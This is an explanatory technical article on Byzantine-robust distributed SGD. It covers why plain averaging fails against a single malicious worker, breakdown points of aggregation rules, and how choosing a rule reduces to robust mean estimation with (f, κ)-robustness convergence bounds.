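# Non-linear gradient aggregation in Byzantine-robust SGD and its link to robust mean estimation

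## What is distributed SGD, and what can a Byzantine worker do to it?

Byzantine-robust stochastic gradient descent is a family of methods for training one machine-learning model on many computers when some of them may send back wrong results. In ordinary distributed training, a central computer averages the results the others send. The robust methods replace only the average, using a function such as a median, whose output a minority of bad inputs cannot change much. Choosing that function is similar to a known problem in statistics, estimating a mean when an unknown part of the data is corrupt.

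### One round of training

A model here is a function with d adjustable numbers, called parameters, which form a vector θ. The loss L(θ) measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers on the training data. The gradient ∇L(θ) is a vector of d slopes, each the rate at which the loss rises as one parameter increases. The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, so training subtracts a small multiple of it from θ, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats.

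Computing the exact gradient requires a pass over all the data, which takes too long when the dataset is large. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true gradient on average. Its random error is called the gradient noise, and σ² denotes an upper bound on the variance of this noise (the expected squared length of the error vector). Averaging over a batch divides the standard deviation of the noise by the square root of the batch size.

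Distributed SGD spreads this work over n machines, the workers, under the direction of one more machine, the server. Pinot and Gupta (2023), in *Introduction to Robust Machine-Learning*, give two reasons for doing so. Inside a datacentre, one machine may be unable to store or process the whole dataset. Between institutions, or between people's phones, it is safer to leave the data where they are and move only the gradients. Training then runs in synchronous rounds, which Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, set out in roughly this form:

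1. The server sends the current parameters θₜ to all n workers.
2. Each honest worker i draws a batch from its own data and computes a gradient gᵢ at θₜ.
3. The workers send their vectors g₁, …, gₙ to the server.
4. The server combines the n vectors into one and takes a step.

The step is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − γ · A(g₁, …, gₙ),

where γ is the step size and A is the aggregation rule, the function that takes n vectors of d numbers each and returns a single vector of d numbers. In classical distributed SGD, A is the plain average, (1/n)(g₁ + … + gₙ).

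In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter language model over the internet with volunteers whom nobody had vetted. A validator chose each round's contributors, and the participants, without a classic central server, rescaled the chosen updates by their median size and averaged them. Hospitals also train models jointly, though less often than the number of papers suggests. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (2026) cites one project that joined 71 sites, but also a count of 107 health-care studies of which only ten reported real deployment.

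### Why the server averages

Suppose that every worker is honest and that all of them draw from the same kind of data, so that each gᵢ is ∇L(θ) plus independent noise of variance at most σ². (Workers with different data send different gradients even without noise, which makes everything below harder.) The average is then unbiased, because each of its terms is. It is also much less noisy than any one worker's gradient. The squared length of the averaged noise expands into n squared terms and a large number of cross terms, and independence makes every cross term zero in expectation. That leaves n terms of at most σ² each, divided by n²:

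E‖(1/n) Σ gᵢ − ∇L(θ)‖² ≤ (1/n²) · nσ² = σ²/n.

With 100 workers, the variance bound falls to a hundredth of its value for one worker, and the typical error falls to a tenth. In effect, the workers have computed one gradient on a batch 100 times as large.

When the workers are equally noisy, the average has the lowest variance of any fixed weighting. If the server gives worker i the weight wᵢ, and the weights sum to one, the variance is σ² Σ wᵢ², which is smallest when every weight equals 1/n. If the noise is Gaussian, no unbiased rule, linear or not, has a lower variance than the average.

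The gain lasts to the end of training. Pinot and Gupta quote a textbook result for smooth losses that also satisfy Polyak's inequality, a condition on their curvature. By this result, the loss after T rounds exceeds its minimum by an amount of order σ²/(nT), up to a constant that depends on the shape of the loss. Doubling the number of workers therefore gives the same accuracy in about half the rounds. This makes the average very hard to improve on with another rule when every worker is honest.

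### Byzantine workers

A Byzantine worker may send the server any vector. If the server simply averages the workers' vectors, a single Byzantine worker can set the update to any value.

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, which is about computer systems whose components may fail by giving conflicting information to different parts of the system. The paper describes generals whose army divisions are camped around an enemy city. They can communicate only by messenger and must agree on a common plan, but some of them are traitors who "may do anything they wish". Lamport later explained that he wanted a story because Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem had shown him how much attention a story attracts. His generals were originally Albanian, but he changed this after a colleague, Jack Goldberg, pointed out that Albanians might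 object.

A worker can be Byzantine through malice or by accident. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists software bugs, network asynchrony and biases in the workers' local datasets alongside deliberate attackers. Pinot and Gupta give a similar list of bugs, hardware crashes, poisoned or irrelevant data, and machines hacked by outsiders.

Hardware can also fail without crashing. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compares language-model training on healthy machines with training on machines that a cloud provider's automated checks had pulled from production because they computed wrong results with no failure signal. Most of the errors in the gradients were fairly small, but some models ended up with different weights, and some runs showed spikes in the loss. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption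 as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026), which uses models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, also reports worse outcomes, including invalid numbers that spread through the computation.

The standard threat model deliberately assumes far worse than a faulty chip, since a guarantee that holds against the worst possible vectors also holds against mild ones. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, the earlier version of their paper, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) assume that the Byzantine workers can collaborate and have full knowledge of the system, including the aggregation rule and the vectors that the honest workers have sent. An attacker can thus look at all the honest gradients of a round before choosing up to f vectors that together do the most damage. The server may know the bound f, but not which workers are Byzantine.

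The attacker does not control the server, which Blanchard and colleagues assume to be reliable (they note that replicating the server could remove this single point of failure). It also cannot alter what honest workers send. This second limit comes from the Byzantine generals problem, where Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives as written and that the receiver knows who sent it, so a traitor can neither alter another general's message nor forge one. A Byzantine worker gains no extra power by staying silent. The server in Blanchard and colleagues' model treats a missing gradient as a vector of zeros, which the worker could have sent anyway, much as the generals treat a missing order as an order to retreat.

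Knowing who sent a message matters because the analysis assumes a bound on the number of Byzantine workers. In an open network, an attacker who can register under many names may exceed that bound without breaking into any honest machine.

The server cannot fully verify a gradient without repeating the worker's computation on the worker's data. Blanchard and colleagues argue that replication, the classical remedy for faulty machines, does not solve this problem. If every machine processes the same sample, the repeated computation defeats the purpose of distributing the work. If the machines only agree on an update, their agreement does not show that any of them computed it from real data. The server must therefore rely on what it can infer from comparing the n vectors it receives.

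### Why f must stay below n/2

Comparison only helps if the honest workers are in the majority. Take a model with a single parameter, let n be even, and let exactly half of the workers be Byzantine. One half of the workers sends −M and the other half sends +M, for some large number M. There are two ways in which this could have come about:

- The first half is honest, the true gradient is −M, and the second half is lying.
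- The second half is honest, the true gradient is +M, and the first half is lying.

The server receives the same n numbers in both cases, so a deterministic rule returns the same output in both. That output is at least M away from one of the two true gradients. The attacker can make M arbitrarily large, so the error cannot be bounded, even though the honest workers all send identical values. The same attack works if more than half of the workers are Byzantine.

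Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, use this kind of symmetry to prove that no deterministic algorithm can be resilient when f ≥ n/2. A server that chooses at random between the two scenarios will still be wrong at least half of the time in one of them. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) uses the same construction, with the values −1 and +1, in a proof that covers learning algorithms guaranteed to succeed only with high probability. This is why the standing assumption is f < n/2, or ε < 1/2 for the Byzantine fraction ε = f/n.

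Distributed SGD with a trusted server has a looser threshold for Byzantine faults than readers may remember from other settings, such as blockchains. Lamport and colleagues show that generals who exchange unsigned messages can reach agreement only if more than two-thirds of them are loyal, because a traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat. A worker in distributed SGD sends one vector to one recipient, so it can't send conflicting messages, and the requirement relaxes to more than half of the workers being honest. The stricter condition returns without the trusted server. Liu and colleagues note that workers connected directly to one another can simulate a server-based algorithm provided that f < n/3.

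### The honest mean and the honest variance

Lamport and colleagues required that all loyal generals follow the same plan and that a few traitors not be able to make them adopt a bad one. They left the second requirement informal, because formalizing it would have meant defining a bad plan. In distributed SGD, a trusted server meets the first requirement, since it alone decides on the update. The second has a natural definition for gradients: an update is bad to the extent that it lies far from what the honest workers would have produced by themselves.

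Let H be the set of honest workers, n − f in number. (If fewer than f workers are in fact Byzantine, the server cannot know that, so a guarantee has to hold for any n − f honest ones.) The honest mean is the average of their vectors,

ḡ = (1/(n − f)) · Σ gᵢ, summed over i in H,

and the honest variance is their average squared distance from it,

V = (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖², summed over i in H.

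The server tries to estimate the honest mean. As argued above, this is the best fixed weighting of the honest gradients when their noise is independent and equally large. If the honest workers also have the same kind of data, its noise variance is at most σ²/(n − f). This target also changes the goal of training, which Ruan and colleagues formulate as minimising the average loss over the honest workers alone, because a Byzantine worker's data may be worthless or deliberately harmful.

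The server cannot compute ḡ directly, since it does not know H. Suppose that n = 5, f = 1 and the model has one parameter. The honest workers send 2, 3, 3 and 4, so the honest mean is 3 and the honest variance is 0.5. The Byzantine worker sends 5, so the server receives 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. If the server excludes a 2, 3, 4 or 5, the mean of the other four values is 3.75, 3.5, 3.25 or 3, respectively. It cannot tell from the values alone that 3 is the honest mean, because 5 is not unusual among them.

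If the honest workers had all sent 3, the odd one out would have been obvious. Lamport and colleagues made the same observation about a vote between attack and retreat, where a few traitors can change the result only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split. Pinot and Gupta apply this to gradients, noting that if every worker has the same data and there is no noise, the honest vectors are identical, V is zero, and the server can take a majority vote. With random batches, the honest vectors differ. If the workers have the same kind of data, the expected value of V is at most σ²(1 − 1/(n − f)), a bound close to σ² when there are many honest workers. A Byzantine vector that stays within this spread looks much like an honest one.

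## Why can no fixed weighted average survive one bad worker?

If the server uses an average, a Byzantine worker does not need to stay within the honest spread, because even a tiny share in the update is enough to cancel everyone else's. Blanchard and colleagues proved this in a lemma that covers the plain average and every other fixed weighting. Suppose that the server computes

A(g₁, …, gₙ) = w₁g₁ + … + wₙgₙ,

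where the weights are fixed numbers and none of them is zero. Let U be any vector of d numbers. Then a single Byzantine worker can make the output equal to U.

To prove it, let worker n be the Byzantine one, and write S = w₁g₁ + … + wₙ₋₁gₙ₋₁ for the weighted sum of what the others send. The worker wants S + wₙgₙ to equal U, so it solves for its own message:

gₙ = (U − S)/wₙ.

Division by wₙ is valid because wₙ is not zero. The proof holds for any number of honest workers and any vectors they send. With a smaller weight, the attacker only needs to send a longer vector, and a server that just averages does not limit vector length.

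An attacker who controls the update also controls the model. If the attacker knows the step size γ, they can choose any parameters θ′ and set the update to U = (θₜ − θ′)/γ, so the server's next step lands exactly on θ′. Smaller steps do not prevent this, because the attacker can make U larger to compensate.

### An example with five workers

In this example, five workers train a model with two parameters. The four honest workers send (1.0, 0.2), (1.2, 0.0), (0.8, 0.1) and (1.0, 0.0), so the honest mean is (1.0, 0.075). The Byzantine worker sends (−6, 4), which moves the average of all five vectors to (−0.4, 0.86).

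All four honest workers' gradients would lower the first parameter, but the server's update raises it. The update also lowers the second parameter more than eleven times as far as the honest mean would. The inner product of the average with the honest mean (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) is about −0.34. A negative value means the two vectors point in broadly opposite directions, so if the honest mean is close to the true gradient, a small step will increase the loss.

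The vector (−6, 4) is a crude attack. To make the average exactly (−1, 0), the attacker uses the lemma to compute the message 5 · (−1, 0) − (4.0, 0.3) = (−9.0, −0.3). *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) uses the same method to reverse training. Its attacker sends −g minus the sum of all the other vectors, where g is the true gradient, so the average becomes −g/n. With 100 workers, this update points straight uphill but is only a hundredth as long as the gradient, so a server that monitored only the size of its updates would detect no sudden jump.

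### How much the attacker has to know

To make the output exactly U, the worker must know its own weight and the sum S, but not the individual vectors in S. Under the standard threat model it knows both, but an attacker can do unlimited damage without this knowledge. If it sends a unit vector multiplied by M, the output has length at least |wₙ|M − ‖S‖, which grows without limit as M does, whatever the honest workers send.

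An attacker with little knowledge can also control the output fairly precisely. If all workers draw from the same kind of data and the server takes the plain average, the attacker can compute one ordinary gradient and multiply it by n − 1 to estimate the sum of the others' vectors. The expected squared distance between the output and the attacker's target U is then at most σ²(1 − 1/n), so the update lands about as close to U as one honest gradient does to the true gradient. A larger batch would reduce the error.

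The attack works only if the bad worker can send any vector. A worker that correctly computes a gradient on mislabelled data cannot do this. Against such limited faults, the plain average can do better than a robust rule when the honest workers' data differ widely.

### What "linear" covers

A rule is linear in the sense of the lemma if the server fixes the weights before it sees the round's vectors. The weights can be unequal, as when a server weights hospitals by their number of patients. The lemma also covers a server that uses a different set of weights for each parameter, because the proof works one coordinate at a time.

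Weights based on past behaviour are also fixed by the time the new vectors arrive. A worker could behave well for a thousand rounds, earn a good weight, and take over the model in the next round. Ruan and colleagues have a separate class for defences that use trust scores to tell malicious updates from honest ones. The lemma still applies to these defences unless a worker's current vector affects its current score.

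The lemma assumes nonzero weights because a worker with zero weight has no influence. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the server could neutralise the Byzantine worker by giving it zero weight, but would first have to identify that worker. If any worker might be Byzantine, the only safe fixed weights are all zero, and the model never learns.

Some non-linear rules resemble weighted averages, but their weights depend on what the workers send. The median of five numbers gives the middle value a weight of 1 and the others 0, so a worker that sends an enormous number moves to the end of the order and gets zero weight. MultiKrum averages the m vectors that lie closest to their neighbours, so each worker's weight is either 1/m or zero. (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust.) The attacker's equation gₙ = (U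 − S)/wₙ no longer works against such rules, because changing gₙ may change the weights.

### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure this weakness by the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of inputs an adversary must replace to push an estimate arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the idea to Hampel's work of 1968 and 1971. They trace the simple version, which counts replaced data points, to Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s.

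The average of n workers' gradients has a breakdown point of 1/n, the lowest possible value. Adding workers reduces the noise in the average but also shrinks the fraction of them that must be corrupted to move it arbitrarily far. With 100 workers, that fraction is one per cent.

The median of n numbers has a breakdown point of ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down. In the example above, the first coordinates are −6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, with a median of 1.0, and replacing −6 with minus six million leaves the median where it is. With two bad values out of five, the median still lies between the smallest and largest honest values. With three, the attacker can move it anywhere. The breakdown point is thus 3/5 for five workers, exactly one half for any even number, and close to one half for any large number. (Some authors count the largest fraction that an estimate can tolerate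 instead. In that convention, which the MIT course notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) follow, the average scores 0 and the median of five numbers scores 2/5.)

No sensible rule can do better than this, for essentially the same reason that f must stay below n/2. Lopuhaa and Rousseeuw proved in *Breakdown points of affine equivariant estimators of multivariate location and covariance matrices* (1991) that the breakdown point is at most ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n for every translation-equivariant estimator of a vector, one whose output shifts by the same amount as the inputs when they all shift together. They also showed that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the inputs, reaches this maximum. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) later based a distributed training method on the geometric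 median.

Without translation equivariance, an estimator can easily have a higher breakdown point and still be of little use. The MIT notes give the example of the smallest length among the inputs, which stays bounded as long as one good input remains. If a server always used the shortest vector it received, its output would stay bounded under the same condition, but a single Byzantine worker could stop the training by sending zeros.

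The average also has a stronger property called affine equivariance, which means that if we stretch, shear or rotate the whole space, the average moves along with the inputs. Robust rules cannot be fully affine equivariant. Davies and Gather place a third of the data at each corner of an equilateral triangle, so by symmetry any affine-equivariant estimate must lie at the centre. If an adversary moves the data at one corner arbitrarily far away, the new triangle is a stretched copy of the old one, so the estimate must stay at its centre and can move without bound. Corrupting a third of the data is therefore enough to break the estimate, and in d dimensions the same construction needs only a fraction 1/(d+1).

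The problem is usually worse in machine learning, because models have far more parameters (d) than there are workers (n). If n is at most d + 1 and the vectors are in general position (none lies in the flat space through the others), then by the symmetry argument every affine-equivariant rule that ignores the workers' order must return the plain average. The coordinate-wise median avoids this because it depends on the choice of axes, and the geometric median because it depends on how the axes are scaled.

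A high breakdown point only guarantees that the error is finite, and it might still be large enough to ruin training. For this reason, *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) uses a stricter definition, which requires the expected squared error below the breakdown point to shrink in proportion to the fraction of Byzantine workers, reaching zero when there are none. Training can also fail at a smaller fraction of Byzantine workers than the aggregation rule's breakdown point. In an experiment in *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023), where each honest worker held images of a different digit, training failed before a quarter of the workers were Byzantine.

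### Why non-linearity is not enough

The lemma excludes linear rules, but non-linear rules are not necessarily safe. The minimum and maximum of n numbers are both non-linear functions, and according to the MIT notes, one bad value can move either of them arbitrarily far.

It also matters where the non-linear step comes. Many training programs average the vectors first and then shorten the result if it exceeds some maximum length C, to keep steps stable. This rule is non-linear and its output is bounded, but the attacker still controls the average, so it can choose any update of length up to C, including one that points straight uphill. If the server instead shortens each worker's vector to length at most C before averaging, one worker can shift the result by at most 2C/n.

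Blanchard and colleagues discuss a more tempting rule, in which the server picks the received vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. In the five-worker example, the server picks (0.8, 0.1), an honest vector. In general, a lone Byzantine worker's vector can be picked only if it is at most n/(n − 2) times as far from the honest mean as the nearest honest vector is.

Two Byzantine workers can defeat it completely. Let m be the average of all n received vectors, Byzantine ones included, which Blanchard and colleagues call the barycentre. For any candidate vector u,

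Σ ‖u − gᵢ‖² = n‖u − m‖² + Σ ‖gᵢ − m‖².

The last sum is the same for every candidate, so the server picks the received vector nearest to the barycentre m. By the lemma, one Byzantine worker can move m anywhere, and a second can submit m itself. That submission is at distance zero from m, so no honest vector can be closer.

For instance, suppose the example has a sixth worker and two of the six are Byzantine. The first sends (−9.0, −0.3), the same vector that would have moved the average of five to (−1, 0). The second sends (−1, 0). The average of all six vectors is then also (−1, 0), so the server picks the second Byzantine worker's vector, although two-thirds of the workers are honest. In Blanchard and colleagues' attack with more than two Byzantine workers, all but one of them shift the average together, and the last one submits that average as its vector. The breakdown point of this rule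 is 2/n, only one worker better than averaging.

The attack depends on squaring the distances, which gives the most remote vectors the most influence. Suppose the server minimises the sum of plain distances instead, and compare an honest vector with a candidate at a distance D far larger than the honest spread. Choosing the remote candidate increases the distance from each honest vector by about D and reduces the distance from each Byzantine one by at most D, so its total is larger as long as the honest workers are in the majority. The geometric median relies on the same property of plain distances, while Krum keeps the squares but counts only each vector's nearest neighbours.

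## Why is choosing the rule a problem of robust mean estimation?

To compare Krum, the geometric median and other non-linear rules, we need to know how an error in the update affects the loss. For smooth losses, the only property of the aggregation rule that matters for the progress a step guarantees is the squared distance between its output and the honest gradient. The server therefore has to estimate a mean from a set of vectors, some of which are corrupted. Statisticians have studied this kind of problem since the 1960s.

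### What an error costs in one step

Write h(θ) for the honest loss, the average loss over the honest workers' data. Suppose for now that honest workers compute their gradients on all their data, so that there is no gradient noise and the honest mean ḡ equals ∇h(θ). The honest loss is L-smooth if moving the parameters by some distance changes its gradient by at most L times that distance. (This L is a constant, not the loss L(θ).) Smoothness limits how fast the loss can curve upwards. For any step from θ to θ′,

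h(θ′) ≤ h(θ) + ⟨∇h(θ), θ′ − θ⟩ + (L/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²,

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product.

Let R be the vector that the aggregation rule returns, and let e = R − ∇h(θ) be its error. With step size 1/L, the parameters move by −R/L, so

h(θ′) ≤ h(θ) − (1/L)⟨∇h(θ), R⟩ + (1/(2L))‖R‖².

Now substitute R = ∇h(θ) + e. The inner product becomes ‖∇h(θ)‖² + ⟨∇h(θ), e⟩, and the squared length becomes ‖∇h(θ)‖² + 2⟨∇h(θ), e⟩ + ‖e‖². The terms that contain ⟨∇h(θ), e⟩ cancel, which leaves the descent inequality

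h(θ) − h(θ′) ≥ (‖∇h(θ)‖² − ‖e‖²)/(2L).

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) bases its convergence proof on this link to robust mean estimation. The loss is certain to fall whenever the estimation error is smaller in norm than the gradient.

In the earlier example with five workers, the four honest gradients have mean (1.0, 0.075) and the Byzantine worker sends (−6, 4). The squared length of the honest mean is about 1.006. The plain average of all five gradients is (−0.4, 0.86), with a squared error of about 2.58, so under the inequality the loss could rise by as much as 0.79/L. The coordinate-wise median is (1.0, 0.1), with a squared error of 0.0006. Using it guarantees that the loss falls by at least 0.5025/L, compared with 0.5028/L for the exact gradient.

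Without further assumptions, the inequality is the best possible. If h(θ) = (L/2)‖θ − c‖², an exact gradient step of size 1/L reaches the minimizer c in one step. A step with error e lands at distance ‖e‖/L from c, where the loss is ‖e‖²/(2L) whatever the direction of the error. On other losses an error may help, for instance by lengthening a step down a gentle slope, but a server can't count on this when an attacker influences the error.

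Smaller steps don't help much either. For any step size γ up to 1/L, the same calculation shows that h decreases by at least (γ/2)(‖∇h(θ)‖² − ‖e‖²). A smaller γ reduces the possible gain and damage by the same factor.

### Over a whole run

Let eₜ be the error in round t, and add up the descent inequality over T rounds. The intermediate losses cancel, and the final loss can't lie below the lowest possible value h*. Writing Δ₀ = h(θ₀) − h* for the initial gap, dividing by T gives

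(1/T) Σ ‖∇h(θₜ)‖² ≤ (1/T) Σ ‖eₜ‖² + 2LΔ₀/T,

with both sums running from t = 0 to T − 1.

The term 2LΔ₀/T depends on how far the loss had to fall, and doubling the number of rounds halves it. The average squared error remains in the bound however long training lasts, so the bound cannot fall below it. If the squared error is 0.01 in every round, the bound on the average squared gradient falls towards 0.01. At that point the error may be as long as the gradient and may cancel it, so that the model does not move.

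The bound depends on the average of the errors over all rounds, so an attacker who causes a small error in each of a million rounds does not raise the floor a million-fold. The attacker may still push the parameters a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat. The bound also covers only the gradient, and a neural network with a small gradient is near a stationary point, which need not be a good minimum.

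### The same problem in statistics

Robust mean estimation is the problem of estimating the mean of a distribution from data points when most of the points come from that distribution but an unknown minority may be arbitrary. The standard models of corruption differ in what the adversary can see and do. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes two that matter here.

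In Huber's contamination model, each data point comes from the mixture

P = (1 − ε)X + εN,

where X is the distribution of interest and N is a noise distribution of the adversary's choice. The adversary picks N without seeing the good points, and can only add bad points among them.

The strong contamination model starts with a random sample of n good points. The adversary inspects them and replaces up to εn of its choice with arbitrary points. It can therefore tailor the bad points to the good ones and delete the most informative good points.

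The parts of a training round match those of the statistical problem closely:

| Robust mean estimation | One round of training |
|---|---|
| Data point | Vector that a worker sends |
| Good points | Honest gradients |
| Corrupted points | Byzantine vectors |
| Corrupted fraction ε | f/n |
| Estimator | Aggregation rule |
| Error of the estimate | Error e in the update |

A Byzantine attacker is stronger than Huber's adversary because it sees the honest vectors before choosing its own. It is usually weaker than the adversary in the strong contamination model because it controls a fixed set of machines, so it can't look at all n honest gradients and then decide which to delete. An estimator that works under strong contamination therefore also works in a training round if the honest workers draw from the same kind of data.

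Robust mean estimation usually leaves some error. Diakonikolas and Kane explain why using two Gaussian distributions with the same spread and means a distance of order ε apart. The distributions overlap so much that an adversary can make them identical by mixing a different noise distribution into each. An estimator then can't tell which mean is right, even with unlimited data, so its error is at least of order ε. Without corruption, more data would eventually remove the error.

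Robust mean estimation also requires the good points to satisfy some regularity condition. Suppose a distribution has mean x, and x is the only value that occurs with positive probability, ε. Without corruption, the mean is easy to find because the first value to appear twice must be x. But an adversary who can replace a fraction ε of the points can remove every copy of x, leaving no information about the mean. Bounds on the spread of the good points exclude such cases, and distributed training needs a similar bound on how much honest gradients differ.

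The reduction also works on a single computer. Suppose somebody has corrupted a fraction ε of the training examples. At given parameters θ, each example yields a gradient, so the gradients form a contaminated sample, and training needs the mean of the clean ones. A robust estimate of this mean can replace the usual average at every step. Training reuses the same examples at each step, so θ soon depends on the data, including the corrupted examples. The analysis therefore has to cover all the parameters that training might reach, because a guarantee that holds with high probability at one θ chosen in advance may not hold at a θ that depends on the data.

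### Where training departs from the textbook

A server may receive gradients from only a few dozen workers, even though a single computer may hold millions of training examples. Diakonikolas and Kane describe an estimator that achieves the optimal error for Gaussian data, though the computation it requires grows exponentially with the dimension. Its guarantee requires on the order of d/ε² points, where d is the dimension and ε is the fraction of corrupted points. With a million parameters and one Byzantine worker in ten, that is about 100 million workers, up to a constant factor. Allouah and colleagues ran their experiments with 17. Even if all 17 workers were honest, their average could be a poor estimate of the population mean. With a million coordinates, each with variance 1, it would typically be about 240 away from that mean.

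For this reason, the theory of Byzantine-robust training usually sets the server a different target. The rule has to come close to the honest mean, and not to the mean of a population behind the honest vectors. The honest mean exists for any number of vectors in any dimension, and defining it takes no assumption about their distribution. The target is also one that the server can hit exactly. When f is zero, the plain average has no error at all, whereas a statistician's estimate of a population mean would still contain sampling error. (With random batches, the honest mean itself misses the honest gradient by the averaged gradient noise, which no choice of rule can remove within a single round.)

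Training also repeats the estimation in every round, against an adversary that remembers earlier rounds. Statistical guarantees typically hold with probability 1 − τ for some small τ, so the chance of at least one failure over T rounds may be as high as Tτ. Choosing a smaller τ fixes this and requires few additional points, since the number needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/τ. The attacker's influence on later rounds is harder to handle. Its vectors in one round affect the parameters in the next, and hence the honest gradients that the rule must average. The attacker may steer the model towards parameters at which the honest workers disagree most. A guarantee that holds for every possible set of input vectors avoids both problems.

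### How the definition of a good rule developed

The earliest formal criterion concerned the direction of the update. In 2017, Blanchard and colleagues called a rule (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if its expected output E[R] satisfies

⟨E[R], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)‖g‖²

for some angle α below 90 degrees, where the honest gradients are independent draws with mean g. They also bounded the size of the output by the size of honest gradients, so that rare but enormous updates could not spoil training. The criterion ensures that the server goes downhill on average.

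Its two drawbacks are that it assumes all honest workers draw from the same distribution and that it does not measure how accurate a rule is. A rule can meet it and still waste most of what the honest workers computed, even when no worker is Byzantine.

The stricter definition in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, which ties the squared error to the Byzantine fraction, dealt with the accuracy. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi later adapted this to workers with different data. In the form that Allouah and colleagues give, a (δ, c)-robust rule satisfies

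E‖R − ḡ‖² ≤ c · (f/n) · ρ²

whenever f/n is at most δ, where ρ² is an upper bound on the expected squared distance between any two honest vectors. The rule must achieve this without being given ρ.

Even when a rule's expected error is bounded, its error can be large in some rounds. One family of methods shuffles the workers' gradients at random, averages them in small groups and applies a robust rule to the group averages. The grouping reduces the variance of the honest gradients on average over the shuffles. However, Allouah and colleagues show that for any particular shuffle, there are inputs whose variance the grouping doesn't reduce, and they argue that such rounds give the attacker its best opportunity.

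In 2022, Farhadkhani and colleagues proposed a condition without probabilities. A rule is an (f, λ)-resilient averaging rule if, for any n vectors and any set S of n − f workers,

‖R − ḡ_S‖ ≤ λ · max ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖,

where ḡ_S is the average over S and the maximum runs over all pairs of workers in S. The set S stands for the unknown honest workers, so the inequality has to hold for every candidate set.

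A guarantee based on the largest distance between two honest gradients has a weakness, because one unusual honest worker can determine that distance. Suppose that 89 of 90 honest workers send 0 and the other sends 1. The largest distance is 1, although the honest variance is only about 0.011. In general, the squared largest distance can be up to 2(n − f) times the variance, so the guarantee becomes looser as more workers join.

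Allouah and colleagues replaced the maximum with the variance. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any set S of n − f workers,

‖R − ḡ_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖gᵢ − ḡ_S‖², summed over i in S.

The number κ is the robustness coefficient, and (f, κ)-robustness implies the older conditions. The variance equals half the average squared distance over all pairs, counting each worker's zero distance to itself, so it is at most half the largest squared distance. An (f, κ)-robust rule is therefore an (f, λ)-resilient averaging rule with λ = √(κ/2). In the example with 90 honest workers, this λ gives a bound on the squared error about 45 times as large as the bound from κ. An (f, κ)-robust rule also meets the (δ, c) condition with c = κn/(2f). This c stays bounded for small f only if κ shrinks in proportion to f/n, as it does for some popular rules but not others.

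According to Bareilles and colleagues, (f, κ)-robustness also implies the 2017 criterion. The criterion's condition on direction is easy to check when the honest workers have the same kind of data. By the definition of κ, the expected output then lies within √κ · σ of the true gradient g, so the condition holds with sin α = √κ · σ/‖g‖, provided that ‖g‖ is larger than √κ · σ. Near a minimum, where the gradient is small, no fixed angle α works, but the error bound still holds.

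For example, five workers, at most one of them Byzantine, might send the numbers 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, whose median is 3. If the worker that sent 5 is Byzantine, the honest mean is also 3, so the median has no error. If the worker that sent 2 is Byzantine, the honest mean is 3.75 and the honest variance is 0.6875. The median's squared error is then 0.5625, or about 0.82 times the variance, so κ for the median with five workers is at least about 0.82.

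The plain average, 3.4, does better on these inputs, with a ratio of at most 0.32, but the definition requires κ to bound the ratio on all inputs. If the last worker sends 500 instead of 5, the average rises to 102.4, and its squared error relative to the other four workers is almost 20,000 times their variance. An attacker can make the ratio arbitrarily large by sending larger numbers, so the average has no finite κ.

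A rule that satisfies (f, κ)-robustness for one κ also satisfies it for every larger κ, so published values of κ are only upper bounds on the smallest valid one. Comparing these bounds may rank two rules wrongly. Bareilles and colleagues therefore define κ* as the smallest valid κ, which is the highest ratio of squared error to honest variance over all inputs and all choices of S. They found that some values researchers had thought tight were not.

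### The convergence theorem

With this definition, the bound on a whole run takes only one more assumption, a limit on how much the honest workers' data differ. Allouah and colleagues assume that there is a number G² such that, at every θ, the average squared distance between an honest worker's true gradient and ∇h(θ) is at most G². Without gradient noise, this average is the honest variance V. An (f, κ)-robust rule then has a squared error of at most κV ≤ κG² in each round, and the inequality for T rounds becomes

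(1/T) Σ ‖∇h(θₜ)‖² ≤ κG² + 2LΔ₀/T.

The theorem assumes that fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine, that the honest loss is L-smooth and bounded below, and that honest gradients are computed on all the data. It doesn't assume convexity, so it also applies to smooth neural networks.

The server still has to decide which of the T models to keep, and it can't measure the honest gradient at any of them. In Allouah and colleagues' algorithm, it keeps the model θ̂ at which the aggregate R was shortest. Their theorem states that

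‖∇h(θ̂)‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4LΔ₀/T.

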